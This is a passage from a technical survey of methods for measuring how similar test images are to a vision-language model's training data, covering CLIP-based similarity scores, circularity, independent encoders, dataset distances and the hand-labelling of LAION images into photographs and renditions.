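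The cause was that the models' scores were on different scales. Suppose an easy question scores 50 with two models and 1,000 with two others, although none of them has seen it. For either high-scoring model, the other three scores are 50, 50 and 1,000, with a median of 50, so its excess is 950 and it looks contaminated. If a third model also scores 1,000, the median of the other four becomes 525 and the excess falls to 475, but all three high-scoring models still look contaminated. In the audit, adding BLIP-2 also halved the largest excess, from about 3,400 to 1,700.

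A third method worked better. It tests whether a model assigns the benchmark a higher probability in its published order than in random orders, which could happen if the model had trained on the file. Qwen2.5-VL showed this effect on SLAKE-En, but BLIP-2 did not. On another benchmark, PathVQA, both LLaVA-OneVision and BLIP-2 showed it, so Xu and colleagues withdrew their finding about LLaVA-OneVision.

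### A scale with a floor and a ceiling

Researchers can also calibrate the distance between whole datasets. In *Watch and Learn*, Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned vision-language models on visual puzzles. To show that their benchmarks didn't simply repeat the training images, they computed embeddings with a SigLIP encoder and compared the datasets' centroids, where a centroid is the average of a dataset's embeddings.

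For each source of training images, they set 0% (the floor) at the distance to held-out images from the same source. They set 100% (the ceiling) at the distance to COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. If *d* is the distance from a benchmark to the training source, its position on the scale is

$$100\%\times\frac{d-d_{\text{floor}}}{d_{\text{ceiling}}-d_{\text{floor}}}$$

For example, with a floor of 0.02 and a ceiling of 0.42, a benchmark at a distance of 0.30 scores 70%.

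Most of the benchmarks scored between 70% and 170% relative to their nearest training source. The exceptions used images from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with simple objects that was also a training source. These benchmarks scored 8%. Among their images, 93% had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to a training image. Shabtay and colleagues excluded these benchmarks from the evaluation.

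They describe the remaining benchmarks as closer to unrelated photographs than to the training data, but the scale doesn't show this because it measures only distances from the training source, not the distance between a benchmark and the photographs. A benchmark at 70% is closer to the training source than the photographs are.

A centroid distance can also hide copies of training images. Suppose 30% of a benchmark's images are a random sample of the training images and the other 70% are everyday photographs. The benchmark's centroid then lies 70% of the way from the training centroid to the photographs' centroid. If the floor is close to zero and distance is measured in a straight line, the benchmark scores about 70%, the same as the lowest-scoring benchmark that Shabtay and colleagues kept.

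The distance between centroids can also make dissimilar sets look identical. Suppose half of the training embeddings point 60° to the left, half point 60° to the right, and all the test embeddings point straight ahead. The average training embedding also points straight ahead, so the cosine distance between the centroids is zero, even though every test image has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to every training image.

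Nearest-neighbour scores for individual images reveal both problems. Shabtay and colleagues report the share of images with a close neighbour only for the CLEVR-based benchmarks, and the similarity threshold of 0.95 that defines "close" needs its own calibration. Running the same search on held-out CLEVR scenes and on photographs would show how often each exceeds that threshold.

Everyday photographs can't serve as the ceiling for a web-trained model, because they are among the most common images in its training data. Researchers would need a kind of image absent from the web crawl, and they would first have to label a sample of the crawl by domain to find one.

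## When the evaluated model's own embeddings do the measuring

Calibration puts similarity scores on a meaningful scale, but it can't correct the error when an encoder misplaces an image in embedding space. This matters most when the encoder is the model under evaluation, because the same error can lower both the image's similarity score and the model's accuracy. Researchers may then blame the lower accuracy on a gap in the training data that doesn't exist.

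### Equal coverage, unequal scores

Suppose a test set has 200 sketches of animals, each with one match in the training set, and people judge all the matches equally close. The matches for 100 of the sketches had captions that named the animal, but the other 100 matches had file names as captions, so the model learned little from them.

| | Useful captions | Useless captions |
|---|---|---|
| Test sketches | 100 | 100 |
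| Closeness of the best training match, judged by people | Equal | Equal |
| Similarity in the model's own embeddings | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Sketches classified correctly | 70 | 35 |

Accuracy rises from 35% to 70% as the model's own similarity score increases, almost exactly as in CLIP's binned curve for ImageNet-Sketch. Both groups had the same visual coverage, but the second group looks as if it had no similar training images.

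Researchers can test for circularity by recomputing the similarities with an encoder that is unlikely to share the model's mistakes. An encoder that represented both groups equally well might give all 200 sketches a similarity of 0.75, and the curve would disappear. Plotting the accuracy of an ImageNet-trained ResNet helps to detect sketches that are hard for any model, but it wouldn't be enough to detect circularity. If the ResNet classified half of each group correctly, that would rule out difficulty, and CLIP's rising curve would wrongly look like an effect of similar training images.

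The error can also go in the other direction. A model that barely distinguishes between sketches may embed them all in one small region. Each sketch would then have a very close neighbour, so measured similarity would be high even though the model's accuracy was low.

### An encoder that ignores style

The choice of encoder also affects which images researchers remove from a training set. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) removed every LAION image that was closer to a test sketch than the closest ImageNet image was. If an encoder mostly ignores style, it places ImageNet's dog photographs close to a dog sketch. A LAION image must then be even closer to be removed, so other dog sketches can stay in the training set.

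The earlier model of an embedding, with a content vector and a style vector weighted by *w*, makes this concrete. Suppose ImageNet's closest image is a photograph of a dog in nearly the same pose as the test sketch, with a content cosine of 0.95. LAION has another dog sketch in a slightly different pose, with a content cosine of 0.90. Their similarities to the test sketch are

$$s_{\text{photo}}=\frac{0.95}{1+w^2}\qquad\qquad s_{\text{sketch}}=\frac{0.90+w^2}{1+w^2}$$

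With *w* = 1, the photograph scores 0.48 and the sketch 0.95, so the researchers remove the sketch. With *w* = 0.2, the photograph scores 0.91 and the sketch 0.90, so they keep the sketch they were worried about. They would instead remove a LAION photograph with a content cosine of 0.97, which would score 0.93.

Whether CLIP ignores style to this extent is uncertain. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) examined a CLIP model whose training captions never named the style. Its intermediate layers separated quick doodles from other kinds of images, even though its final embeddings could be aligned across styles. A similarity score based on the final embeddings could therefore miss a difference that the intermediate layers represent.

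However, web captions often name the style, and CLIP matched styles better than DINOv2 in the small test by Wang and colleagues. In CLIP's embedding space, LAION was also closer than ImageNet to the sketches, but ImageNet was closer than LAION to ImageNet's validation photographs. An encoder that ignored style completely would probably not have shown this reversal. CLIP may still partly ignore style, which would also affect a domain classifier built on its embeddings.

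### How closely the measure and the model are related

Circularity can arise in three ways, and a single score can involve more than one:

- **The same weights.** The evaluated model also supplies the embeddings, so every misplaced image can affect both the similarity and the accuracy. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, come close to this. They measured similarity with a pretrained CLIP encoder and evaluated models fine-tuned from it.
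- **The same family, objective or training data.** The two networks are different but may have learned many of the same mistakes. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured similarity with CLIP ViT-B/16+ and evaluated CLIP ViT-B/32, which they trained themselves.
- **The correct label in the score.** The score compares an image with the name of its true class. Since CLIP classifies images by making such comparisons, the score already contains part of the answer. Teterwak and colleagues' main score is of this type.

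The encoder used to measure similarity can be independent of one evaluated model but identical to part of another. For example, the SigLIP encoder that Shabtay and colleagues used could share its weights with the DatologyAI team's models, which were built on SigLIP2. Researchers should therefore name both the encoder that produced the scores and the one inside the evaluated model.

### The 2023 check with a larger CLIP

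Mayilvahanan and colleagues did check whether their choice of encoder mattered. They computed each test image's nearest-neighbour similarity to ImageNet's training set with ViT-B/16+, then again with CLIP ViT-L/14, a much larger model trained on LAION-400M. They compared the two sets of scores by rank correlation, which is 1 when both encoders put the test images in the same order:

| Test set | Rank correlation |
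|---|---|
| ImageNet-Val | 0.93 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.90 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.87 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.86 |
| ObjectNet | 0.80 |

These correlations are high, but some images still change rank between encoders. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.87 means that about 16% of the sketches score above the median with one encoder and below it with the other. For ObjectNet, the share is about 20%.

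The check mainly tests whether the size of the CLIP model matters. Both encoders learned to match images with captions, so they could agree because they make the same mistakes. The check also used neighbours from ImageNet, which is almost entirely photographs, whereas the accuracy curve and image removal relied on neighbours from LAION. Even perfect agreement on ImageNet wouldn't show that the encoders agree about which of LAION's millions of drawings are closest to a test sketch.

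Mayilvahanan and colleagues also argued that CLIP captures visual similarity well, based on previous research and on looking at the neighbours, but acknowledged that they couldn't guarantee they had removed every highly similar image. A stronger check would be to repeat the LAION search with an encoder outside the CLIP family, such as DINOv2, and compare the accuracy curves and the lists of images to remove with the originals.

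### What image–label alignment measures

Teterwak and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on labelled images from several domains, such as clip art and product photographs, and tested it on a domain they had left out of training. They used DomainBed, a collection of five datasets for such tests.

Accuracy rose only slightly with the first measure, nearest-neighbour similarity to LAION-400M. Averaged across the five datasets, accuracy was 76.2% on test images with a similarity above 0.86 and 69.9% on those below it. In one dataset, accuracy was higher on the less similar images.

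This weak relationship is evidence against a very strong circular effect. The similarities came from the encoder the models started from, so if images misplaced by that encoder were a major cause of errors, accuracy should have risen steeply with similarity. However, fine-tuning may have corrected some of those errors, and it gave the models other images to learn from. On one dataset, OfficeHome, accuracy rose strongly with similarity to the fine-tuning images.

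Teterwak and colleagues then computed an alignment score for each image, which is the cosine similarity between the image's embedding *u* and the embedding of a text naming its true class, such as "A photo of a dog":

$$\text{AlignmentScore}=\cos(u,v_{\text{true}})$$

They computed this score before fine-tuning and compared it with accuracy afterwards. Accuracy was close to zero for some low scores and close to perfect for high ones. Their alignment hypothesis is that a fine-tuned model will do well on an image if and only if pretraining has already aligned the image with its class name.

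They used the score to divide DomainBed into two parts:

1. They discarded images scoring below 0.15, because inspection showed that too many had wrong labels.
2. They discarded images scoring above 0.4, which often contained written text related to the label.
3. They called the remaining images above 0.21 "in-pretraining" (DomainBed-IP) and those below it "out-of-pretraining" (DomainBed-OOP). They chose 0.21 because accuracy began to improve markedly around that point.

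The table shows average accuracy across the five datasets. CLIPood and MIRO + MPA are fine-tuning methods meant to preserve what CLIP has learned, and the last row is a model that also trained on labelled images from the test domain:

| Model | In-pretraining (%) | Out-of-pretraining (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 | 30.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.1 | 47.0 | 24.1 |
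| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 | 27.6 |
| MIRO + MPA | 84.1 | 57.2 | 26.9 |
| Also trained on the test domain | 91.0 | 75.8 | 15.2 |

The difference in the first row arises partly because CLIP chooses the class with the highest score. Suppose the best wrong class usually scores 0.20. CLIP then gets an image right if its alignment score is 0.25 and wrong if it is 0.17, regardless of what was in the training data. Choosing the threshold from the accuracy curve also makes the difference larger.

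Teterwak and colleagues also tried CLIP's probability for the true class as a score. This score overlaps with accuracy even more clearly, since any image with a probability above 0.5 is necessarily classified correctly. They preferred the alignment score because its scale was more consistent across datasets.

Fine-tuning could have taught the models to recognize the poorly aligned images, so the results for the fine-tuned models aren't true by definition. Fine-tuning mostly failed to do this. On the PACS dataset, for example, CLIP misclassified 160 of the out-of-pretraining images before fine-tuning, and CLIPood corrected only 62 of them. On the in-pretraining images, CLIPood corrected 70 mistakes and introduced 179 new ones. The alignment hypothesis is therefore useful for studying what fine-tuning adds.

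### Why "out-of-pretraining" doesn't mean unseen

The alignment score measures how well CLIP had learned to connect an image with its label, although the names of the two groups suggest that CLIP had seen one kind of image and not the other. Teterwak and colleagues make no assumption about how CLIP learned that connection. They found exact duplicates of some test images in LAION, and the score could still class such an image as out-of-pretraining.

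The contents of the out-of-pretraining group also make it unlikely that such images were absent from the pretraining data. In PACS and VLCS, another dataset, most of the group's images belonged to the class "person". LAION must contain a vast number of images of people, but their captions may mention a name, a job or an activity instead of the word "person". The group also included cars in front of historical buildings and beds in children's rooms. In most of the datasets, images with smaller objects had lower alignment scores, probably because the class name described less of the picture.

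Some of these images are simply harder to classify, since even the model that trained on the test domain scored 15 points lower on the out-of-pretraining images. Although CLIP produced the scores, the split also predicted the accuracy of models that started from DINOv2. On OfficeHome, accuracy with DINOv2 was 87.4% for the in-pretraining images and 58.9% for the others, compared with 90.7% and 60.0% with the original CLIP. The split therefore reflects more than one CLIP model's mistakes. Teterwak and colleagues attribute the agreement to similar web training data, but difficult images could also explain it.

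A score can compare images with class names without using the correct answer. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) uses the distance from an image to the closest class name, whichever class that is:

$$d(u)=1-\max_c \cos(u,v_c)$$

If a dog sketch scores 0.28 for "cat" and 0.17 for "dog", its alignment score is 0.17, but this distance is 0.72 (1 − 0.28) because it uses the "cat" score. The distance doesn't show whether the model is right. Using it to evaluate the CLIP model that produced it would still be circular, because the same weights produce both the distance and the predictions.

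Scores based on text also depend on how well CLIP has learned the class name. *MV-RAG* (2025), a paper on generating several views of an object, reports that CLIP gives nearly the same score to a rare object's specific name and to its general class. In three examples, CLIP also scored a faulty generated image higher than a real picture of the object. *MV-RAG* therefore compares images with images, using CLIP, DINOv2 and a retrieval model fine-tuned from CLIP. Because two of these encoders come from CLIP, agreement among the three is weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated encoders would be.

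### When a model's own embeddings are appropriate

For some questions, the evaluated model's own embeddings are the right choice. Researchers may want to know which training images the model embeds near a test image, even if people would not consider them similar. A developer may want to predict which new inputs a model will misclassify. A low similarity score is useful for this even if the model misplaced the image and the training data does contain similar ones. The circularity is a problem only when the developer reports the score as a measurement of the training data.

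Removal experiments also check the similarity scores against a measure that doesn't depend on the embeddings: the accuracy of a newly trained model. If CLIP's scores had reflected only its own mistakes, removing the highest-scoring images from the training set should have lowered accuracy no more than removing random ones. In the 2023 study, removing the highest-scoring images lowered it much more.

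Mayilvahanan and colleagues also used CLIP's similarities to remove images from ImageNet, then trained ResNet-18 networks, small image classifiers that learn from class labels and have no text encoder, on the rest. Removing the images most similar to the test set again hurt performance more than removing random ones, so CLIP's similarities were useful even for a very different network.

The effect was smaller for ResNet-18 than for CLIP. CLIP may be more sensitive because the images were chosen using a related model, but the two experiments also used different training sets. LAION contains many images unrelated to ImageNet's classes, so a similarity ranking can do more to separate useful images from useless ones.

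A large drop in accuracy after removal is good evidence that the removed images mattered, even if the encoder was imperfect. A small drop could mean either that the similar images were unimportant or that the encoder ignored style and left them in the training set.

### Choosing an independent encoder

An independent encoder shares neither weights nor, as far as possible, training data and objective with the evaluated model. Full independence is rare among encoders that are good enough to use. For a web-trained CLIP, the main options compare as follows:

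| Encoder | What it shares with CLIP | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Another CLIP | Objective, and often training data | May make the same mistakes |
| SigLIP | Training on images with captions | Still a close relative |
| DreamSim | Includes CLIP and OpenCLIP | Partly the same embeddings |
| DINOv2 | Training on web images, but without captions | May weigh style less heavily |
| ResNet trained on ImageNet | Little | May represent sketches badly |

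The last row shows why it isn't enough for the second encoder to be independent of the evaluated model. A network trained almost only on photographs may make its own errors in placing sketches. DINOv2 is probably the best second encoder for CLIP, provided that researchers also check how well it recognizes similarities in style.

Recent results suggest that even good encoders often disagree on the exact nearest neighbour. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched for the neighbours of 1,024 Wikipedia images in collections of up to a million. Two DINOv2 models of different sizes found the same nearest image in only 35% to 45% of cases. Agreement between DINOv2 and CLIP was lower, though far above the one in a million expected by chance.

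One reason may be that large collections contain many near-ties. With DINOv2, the average similarity to the nearest neighbour rose from 0.80 in the smallest collection to 0.91 in the largest, and for ten neighbours it rose from 0.72 to 0.89. When the top candidates are nearly tied, a tiny change in the embeddings can put a different image first while barely changing the nearest-neighbour similarity. Two encoders can therefore identify mostly the same test images as having close matches but match them to different images.

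Encoders also agree more on the overall arrangement of images than on a particular image's neighbours. Koepke and colleagues used each encoder to compute the distance between every pair of images in a set, then compared the rankings. The correlation was about 0.95 for encoders from the same family and 0.82 between DINOv2 and DINOv3. Claims about broad groups of images should therefore depend less on the encoder than claims about a particular neighbour.

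Some disagreement is unavoidable. Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić (2026), in *To Align or Not To Align*, derived a limit on the share of neighbours that two perfectly trained encoders can have in common:

$$\text{overlap}\le 1-\frac{\gamma}{1-\varepsilon}$$

Here γ measures how much the two training objectives differ in which items count as neighbours, and ε is a small constant that smooths the neighbour lists. If the ideal lists have six of ten neighbours in common, γ is about 0.4 and the overlap can't exceed about 0.6. More training wouldn't remove the disagreement, because the encoders are learning different kinds of similarity. The formula explains the disagreement but can't predict its size for a given pair, because the ideal lists are unknown.

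Two networks may also agree partly because their architectures are similar, rather than because of what they learned. Gröger and colleagues compared 21 pairs of vision-model families and found that pairs that shared more neighbours before training also tended to share more afterwards, with a correlation of 0.69.

Agreement also has to be measured by searching a collection of realistic size. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) points out that the overlap for a fixed number of neighbours falls as the collection grows, even if the relationship between the models stays the same. The ten closest of 1,000 images are the closest 1%, which in LAION-400M would be 4 million images.

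### Combining encoders with other evidence

Researchers who measure similarity with both CLIP and DINOv2 can plot accuracy against each encoder's scores. If accuracy rises with CLIP's scores but not with DINOv2's, circularity is a plausible explanation. If it rises with both, CLIP's mistakes can't easily explain the trend, although the difficulty of the images still might.

How to combine the encoders depends on which error would be worse. To claim that a test image has a close training match, researchers could require both encoders to find one. To remove all similar images, they should remove any image that either encoder flags. For example, if CLIP and DINOv2 each flag 8 million images and 5 million appear on both lists, researchers would remove 11 million, and the random control must remove the same number.

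People can check whether the encoders' matches are real, but they can't look through 400 million images, so they have to judge candidates that an encoder has already found. If every encoder misses a similar image, reviewers will never see it. The candidates should come from several encoders, with some random images mixed in. In the example with 200 sketches, reviewing each sketch's best matches would probably show that both groups had equal coverage. Reviewers also need to know whether to judge subject, style or both.

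**Source metadata** includes captions, web addresses and records of where an image was made. It doesn't depend on how an encoder measures similarity. In TerraIncognita, one of DomainBed's datasets, each domain is a wildlife camera's location, so camera records can show whether the fine-tuning data included the test location. For sketches, researchers could search LAION for captions containing "drawing" or for websites that publish clip art. This would find some images that a search using embeddings had missed, but not drawings whose captions mention only the subject.

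Metadata isn't fully independent of CLIP either, because LAION-400M's makers used CLIP to filter the captions that researchers would search. A caption containing "drawing" is still just as useful as evidence that drawings were present. But researchers can't use the remaining captions to determine how common drawings were on the web, or how many drawings in LAION have captions that don't mention their style.

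## Measuring whether a domain is present in the training data

Captions can't show how many of LAION's images are drawings, so someone has to look at the images or train a classifier to identify the drawings. Either way, they need a rule for what counts as a drawing.

### Where a domain ends

Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024) describe domains as the result of collecting data from particular sources under particular conditions, and note that domains are often hard to quantify. A pencil sketch on white paper is easy to assign to a domain. A tattoo of a wolf is a drawing, but a photograph of it also shows skin. A book cover can carry a photograph or a cartoon, and a photographed shoe can have a logo on it. Definitions of style don't settle such cases. *DiffSim* (2024) reports that people often define artistic style by global characteristics such as color, brushwork, composition and perspective,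 which gives no cut-off between a drawing and a photograph.

ImageNet-A doesn't have even a fuzzy domain boundary, because its makers chose photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled 1,000 of them by hand, 974 were natural images. To find "ImageNet-A's domain" in LAION, researchers would have to search for images that one particular network gets wrong, so what they found would depend more on the network than on the data.

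*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, uses photographs from existing collections of everyday scenes and city streets. It counts an object as OOD if it is a minor part of the scene or has an unusual form. To find such objects, it uses scores from CLIP and a second model, BLIP-2, and flags an object if its name scores below a threshold or if the name of something else scores higher. As with Teterwak and colleagues' alignment score, a low score doesn't show that the training data lacked the object, though the object may well be hard to recognize.

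Researchers can search for a domain only if a person can decide whether an image belongs to it without running a model. A person can tell whether most images are drawings or photographs, though some, such as photographs of tattoos, are hard to classify.

### Distances between whole datasets

A distance between two datasets seems to avoid the problem of definition because it requires only the images and no rule about style. Three kinds are common.

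**The proxy A-distance** measures how easily a classifier can tell two datasets apart. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, compute it as follows:

1. They label the items from one dataset 0 and the items from the other 1.
2. They train a classifier on part of this mixture to predict the label.
3. They measure its error *e* on the rest and calculate

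$$\hat d_A = 2(1-2e)$$

With equal numbers of examples from both datasets, a classifier that can only guess has an error of 0.5, which gives a distance of 0, and a perfect classifier gives a distance of 2. If the numbers are unequal, the error rates on the two datasets have to be weighted equally. Otherwise, a classifier comparing all 50,889 sketches in ImageNet-Sketch with all 199.7 million images in LAION-200M could label every image "LAION" and get an error of about 0.025% and a distance of 1.999 without having learned any difference between the datasets.

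The distance also depends on the classifier. Ganin and colleagues used a linear classifier or a small neural network, and a stronger classifier can find differences that a weaker one misses, including some that may have nothing to do with style. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite work in which classifiers could tell large, varied image datasets apart with high accuracy, so the distance between two web crawls could be large even if both were full of sketches.

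**Maximum mean discrepancy** (MMD) compares average similarities. It uses a kernel *k*, which is a function that scores how similar two items are. If *x* and *x′* are random training items and *t* and *t′* are random test items, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(t,t') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,t)$$

The value is zero if items are as similar across the two datasets as they are within them. It is also the squared distance between the datasets' averages in a space defined by the kernel. If the kernel is the dot product of two embeddings, the value is the squared distance between centroids and has the same weaknesses that centroid distance had in Shabtay and colleagues' comparison. Other kernels can also detect differences in spread and shape.

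Like a similarity score, an MMD value needs a null distribution. Lin and colleagues applied their OOD rules to a training set and a validation set, and wanted to show that the two resulting collections were alike. They repeatedly split the training collection at random, computed MMD² between the parts, and used the 95th percentile as their tolerance. They accepted the two collections as equivalent because the upper confidence bound of the MMD² between them was below this tolerance. The random parts should be as large as the samples in the real comparison, since small samples differ more by chance.

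**Diversity shift and correlation shift** separate new features from changed associations. The definitions come from Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, an unrelated project despite its name. Let *p* and *q* be the training and test distributions of a feature *z* that doesn't determine the label, such as the background. Let *S* be the set of values that occur in only one of the two datasets, and *T* the values that occur in both. Then

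$$D_{\text{div}}=\frac12\int_S |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}}=\frac12\int_T \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

Correlation shift and diversity shift both range from 0 to 1. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' example of cats and dogs that swap settings, the correlation shift is 0.8 and the diversity shift is 0. In their example of day and night photographs, the diversity shift is 1 and the correlation shift is 0. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses this distinction and describes diversity shift as test data from a region of the input space "unseen during training", which sounds like what a claim about an unseen style requires.

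Measuring it is harder. Ye and colleagues train a network to tell the two datasets apart, reduce each image to eight numbers, and estimate the densities *p* and *q* from those. They count a point toward diversity shift if either density is below 10⁻¹². Some of their results are difficult to believe:

| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| PACS (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) | 0.81 | 0.00 |
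| ImageNet-R, compared with ImageNet | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet-A, compared with ImageNet | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| ImageNet-V2, compared with ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.49 |

ImageNet-R consists mostly of renditions and ImageNet mostly of photographs, yet the diversity shift between them is only 0.06. PACS has a similar contrast in style and scores 0.81. ImageNet-V2, whose makers repeated ImageNet's procedure, has the largest correlation shift in the table, at 0.49. Ye and colleagues suggest that this shift helps explain why models do worse on ImageNet-V2. But the dataset has only ten images per class, which is very few for estimating a density in eight dimensions, so the measured shift may be largely noise. For one medical dataset, the estimated diversity shift was 1.07, which is above the theoretical maximum.

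### How a large distance can hide millions of drawings

LAION-200M contains at least 15.7 million renditions, but the proxy A-distance can still suggest that it has almost nothing in common with ImageNet-Sketch. For example, if a classifier separated a random sample of LAION-200M from ImageNet-Sketch with an error of 5%, the distance would be 2(1 − 2 × 0.05) = 1.8 out of a possible 2.

Both can be true because the distance depends on the share of renditions in LAION, and most of LAION is something else. Suppose a share π of the training set consists of renditions exactly like those in the test set, and the rest are photographs. The best possible classifier assigns every rendition to the test set. It is then wrong only about the training set's renditions, so with equal numbers from both datasets its error is π/2 and

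$$\hat d_A = 2(1-\pi)$$

With π = 0.079, the strict estimate for LAION-200M, the distance is 1.84. MMD shrinks by the same factor of 1 − π, because LAION's average lies only a fraction π of the way from the photographs to the renditions. The table shows all three measures for different shares:

| Share of renditions in the training set | Proxy A-distance | MMD, compared with photographs alone | Diversity shift |
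|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.001% | 2.00 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 7.9% | 1.84 | 92% | 0.46 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 50% | 0.25 |

Going from no renditions to 16 million changes the proxy A-distance by less than a tenth. Researchers couldn't recognize that change, because they don't know what the distance would have been without the renditions. An imperfect classifier or a slightly different type of drawing could easily have the same effect.

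Diversity shift does better in theory. It drops from 1 to 0.5 as soon as the training set contains any renditions, because half of it measures the share of test data that falls where the training distribution has no density. A claim about an unseen style depends on that half, which researchers could report separately. But they have to estimate diversity shift from samples. If 0.001% of LAION-200M were renditions, the full dataset would contain about 2,000 of them, but a random sample the size of ImageNet-Sketch would contain at most one about 90% of the time. The estimated shift would then stay close to 1.

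To find out whether a domain is present in the training data, researchers have to count the training examples that belong to it. They developed distances between datasets for other purposes. Ganin and colleagues, for example, use a distance to train networks whose internal features look the same for old and new data, because theory links a smaller distance to a lower error on the new data.

### Labelling 19,000 images

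Mayilvahanan and colleagues did this for LAION-200M. They labelled a sample by hand, trained classifiers on the labels, and ran the classifiers on all 199.7 million images. They used three classes, and based the distinction on texture:

- **Natural** images preserve fine-grained texture. Besides ordinary photographs, this class includes photographs with watermarks, objects with common logos, book covers with realistic pictures, and high-quality computer renders.
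- **Renditions** have flat or simplified textures. They include sketches, paintings, graphics and stylized book covers, as well as photographs altered so heavily that most of the texture is gone.
- **Ambiguous** images have elements of both or of neither. Examples are tattoos with a lot of visible skin, sculptures surrounded by real objects, collages, and images that consist mainly of text.

The ambiguous class lets researchers leave images that are hard to categorize, such as an image of a tattoo, out of both the photograph and drawing groups. Without this class, an annotator would have to put the tattoo in one of the two groups, and the classifier would learn an arbitrary boundary.

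The texture rule also limits the claims that the labels can support. The training data for a model trained only on "natural" images may still include computer-generated ones. ImageNet-R's definition of a rendition is broader and includes toys and origami. A photograph of a plush dog preserves the texture of the fabric, so researchers who need to exclude toys would have to write a different rule.

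One annotator labelled all 19,000 LAION images at 750 to 1,000 an hour, or about four seconds each, and then checked them again. A rough classifier sped up the work by suggesting a label for each image, and the annotator corrected the suggestions in batches of 25. Seeing the suggestions may have made the annotator more likely to accept them in doubtful cases. The annotator's team also labelled 1,000 images from each of 12 test sets.

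To check the labels, two more annotators labeled 3,000 of the LAION images. The final label was the majority vote, or "ambiguous" if there was no consensus, and it matched the original label for 93% of the images. The original label probably counted as one of the three votes, though this isn't stated. If so, 93% overstates how often individual annotators agree, because the vote would change a label mainly when both new annotators disagreed with it. If their disagreements were independent, each could have disagreed with the original label on about 26% of the images, since 0.26² is about 0.07. All the annotators co-wrote the study, so they knew the rules better than an outsider would. The classifiers' results barely changed with the new labels, which suggests that most disagreements concerned borderline images.

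### Four kinds of classifier

The researchers trained the classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images and kept two sets of 3,000, each with 1,000 images per class. They used the validation set to choose thresholds and the test set to check the results. All four kinds of classifier start from a CLIP image encoder trained on two billion LAION images:

- **Style descriptors** are embeddings that reflect style and ignore subject. An early version used Gram matrices, according to *DiffSim*. A Gram matrix records which visual features occur together anywhere in an image, regardless of where they are. *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (2024) introduced the newer version that Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested. Its training combines 511,921 images carrying 3,840 style tags with pairs of altered copies, using only alterations that preserve style, such as flips. To classify an image,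 the program looks at the styles of its nearest labelled neighbours.
- **Density ratios** are the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used to divide test sets, this time comparing one class with everything else.
- **Centroids** are the average CLIP embeddings of each class. The program assigns an image to the nearest one, with no further training.
- **Fine-tuning** continues to train the CLIP encoder itself on the labelled images, with a new final layer that chooses among the three classes.

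Estimating density ratios with a classifier requires accurate probabilities. If the classifier outputs 99% when the true figure is 90%, the odds rise from 9 to 99 and the ratio is wrong by a factor of 11. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore rescaled their classifier's outputs until the probabilities matched the observed frequencies. They also divided each test set into ten parts and scored each part with a classifier trained on the other nine, so that no image was scored by a classifier trained on its label.

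Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared the classifiers by precision and recall. For natural images, precision is the share of the images a classifier accepts that are really natural, and recall is the share of all natural images that it accepts. A stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. They set each threshold to reach 98% precision on the validation set, then picked the classifier with the highest recall. The table shows the best version of each kind:

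| Classifier | Natural images found (%) | Renditions found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Style descriptors | 26 | 26 |
| Density ratios | 8 | 35 |
| Centroids | 35 | 11 |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 41 | 27 |

They chose a fine-tuned classifier for natural images and a density-ratio classifier for renditions, and counted an image as ambiguous if the two disagreed. Style descriptors may have done worse because they learned to tell thousands of artistic styles apart rather than to separate art from photographs.

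Precision on the validation set is slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds on that set. On the test set, the fine-tuned classifier's precision for natural images was 95%. The density-ratio classifier's precision stayed at 98% for renditions but fell to 72% for natural images. At its threshold for natural images, it accepted only about 80 of the 1,000 natural validation images, too few to set that threshold reliably.

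Because all four kinds build on CLIP, they could make the same mistakes as the CLIP models under evaluation. The human labels help catch these mistakes, since a drawing that CLIP mistakes for a photograph counts as an error in the test set. Nearest-neighbour scores lack this check.

### What the datasets contain

Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran the two classifiers at the strict thresholds, which they treat as a lower bound, and at the default thresholds, which give a more balanced estimate. The table compares both sets of results with the hand labels. All figures are percentages, and the remaining images are ambiguous.

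| Dataset | Natural: strict | Natural: default | Natural: by hand | Renditions: strict | Renditions: default | Renditions: by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M | 28.4 | 60.7 | 48.8 | 7.9 | 13.9 | 26.2 |
| ImageNet, training | 36.0 | 89.2 | – | 0.4 | 1.2 | – |
| ImageNet-Val | 35.7 | 89.1 | 93.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 36.0 | 88.5 | 94.5 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 43.3 | 93.8 | 97.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
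| ObjectNet | 50.3 | 90.2 | 91.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 3.6 | 9.8 | 2.2 | 52.8 | 64.4 | 85.9 |
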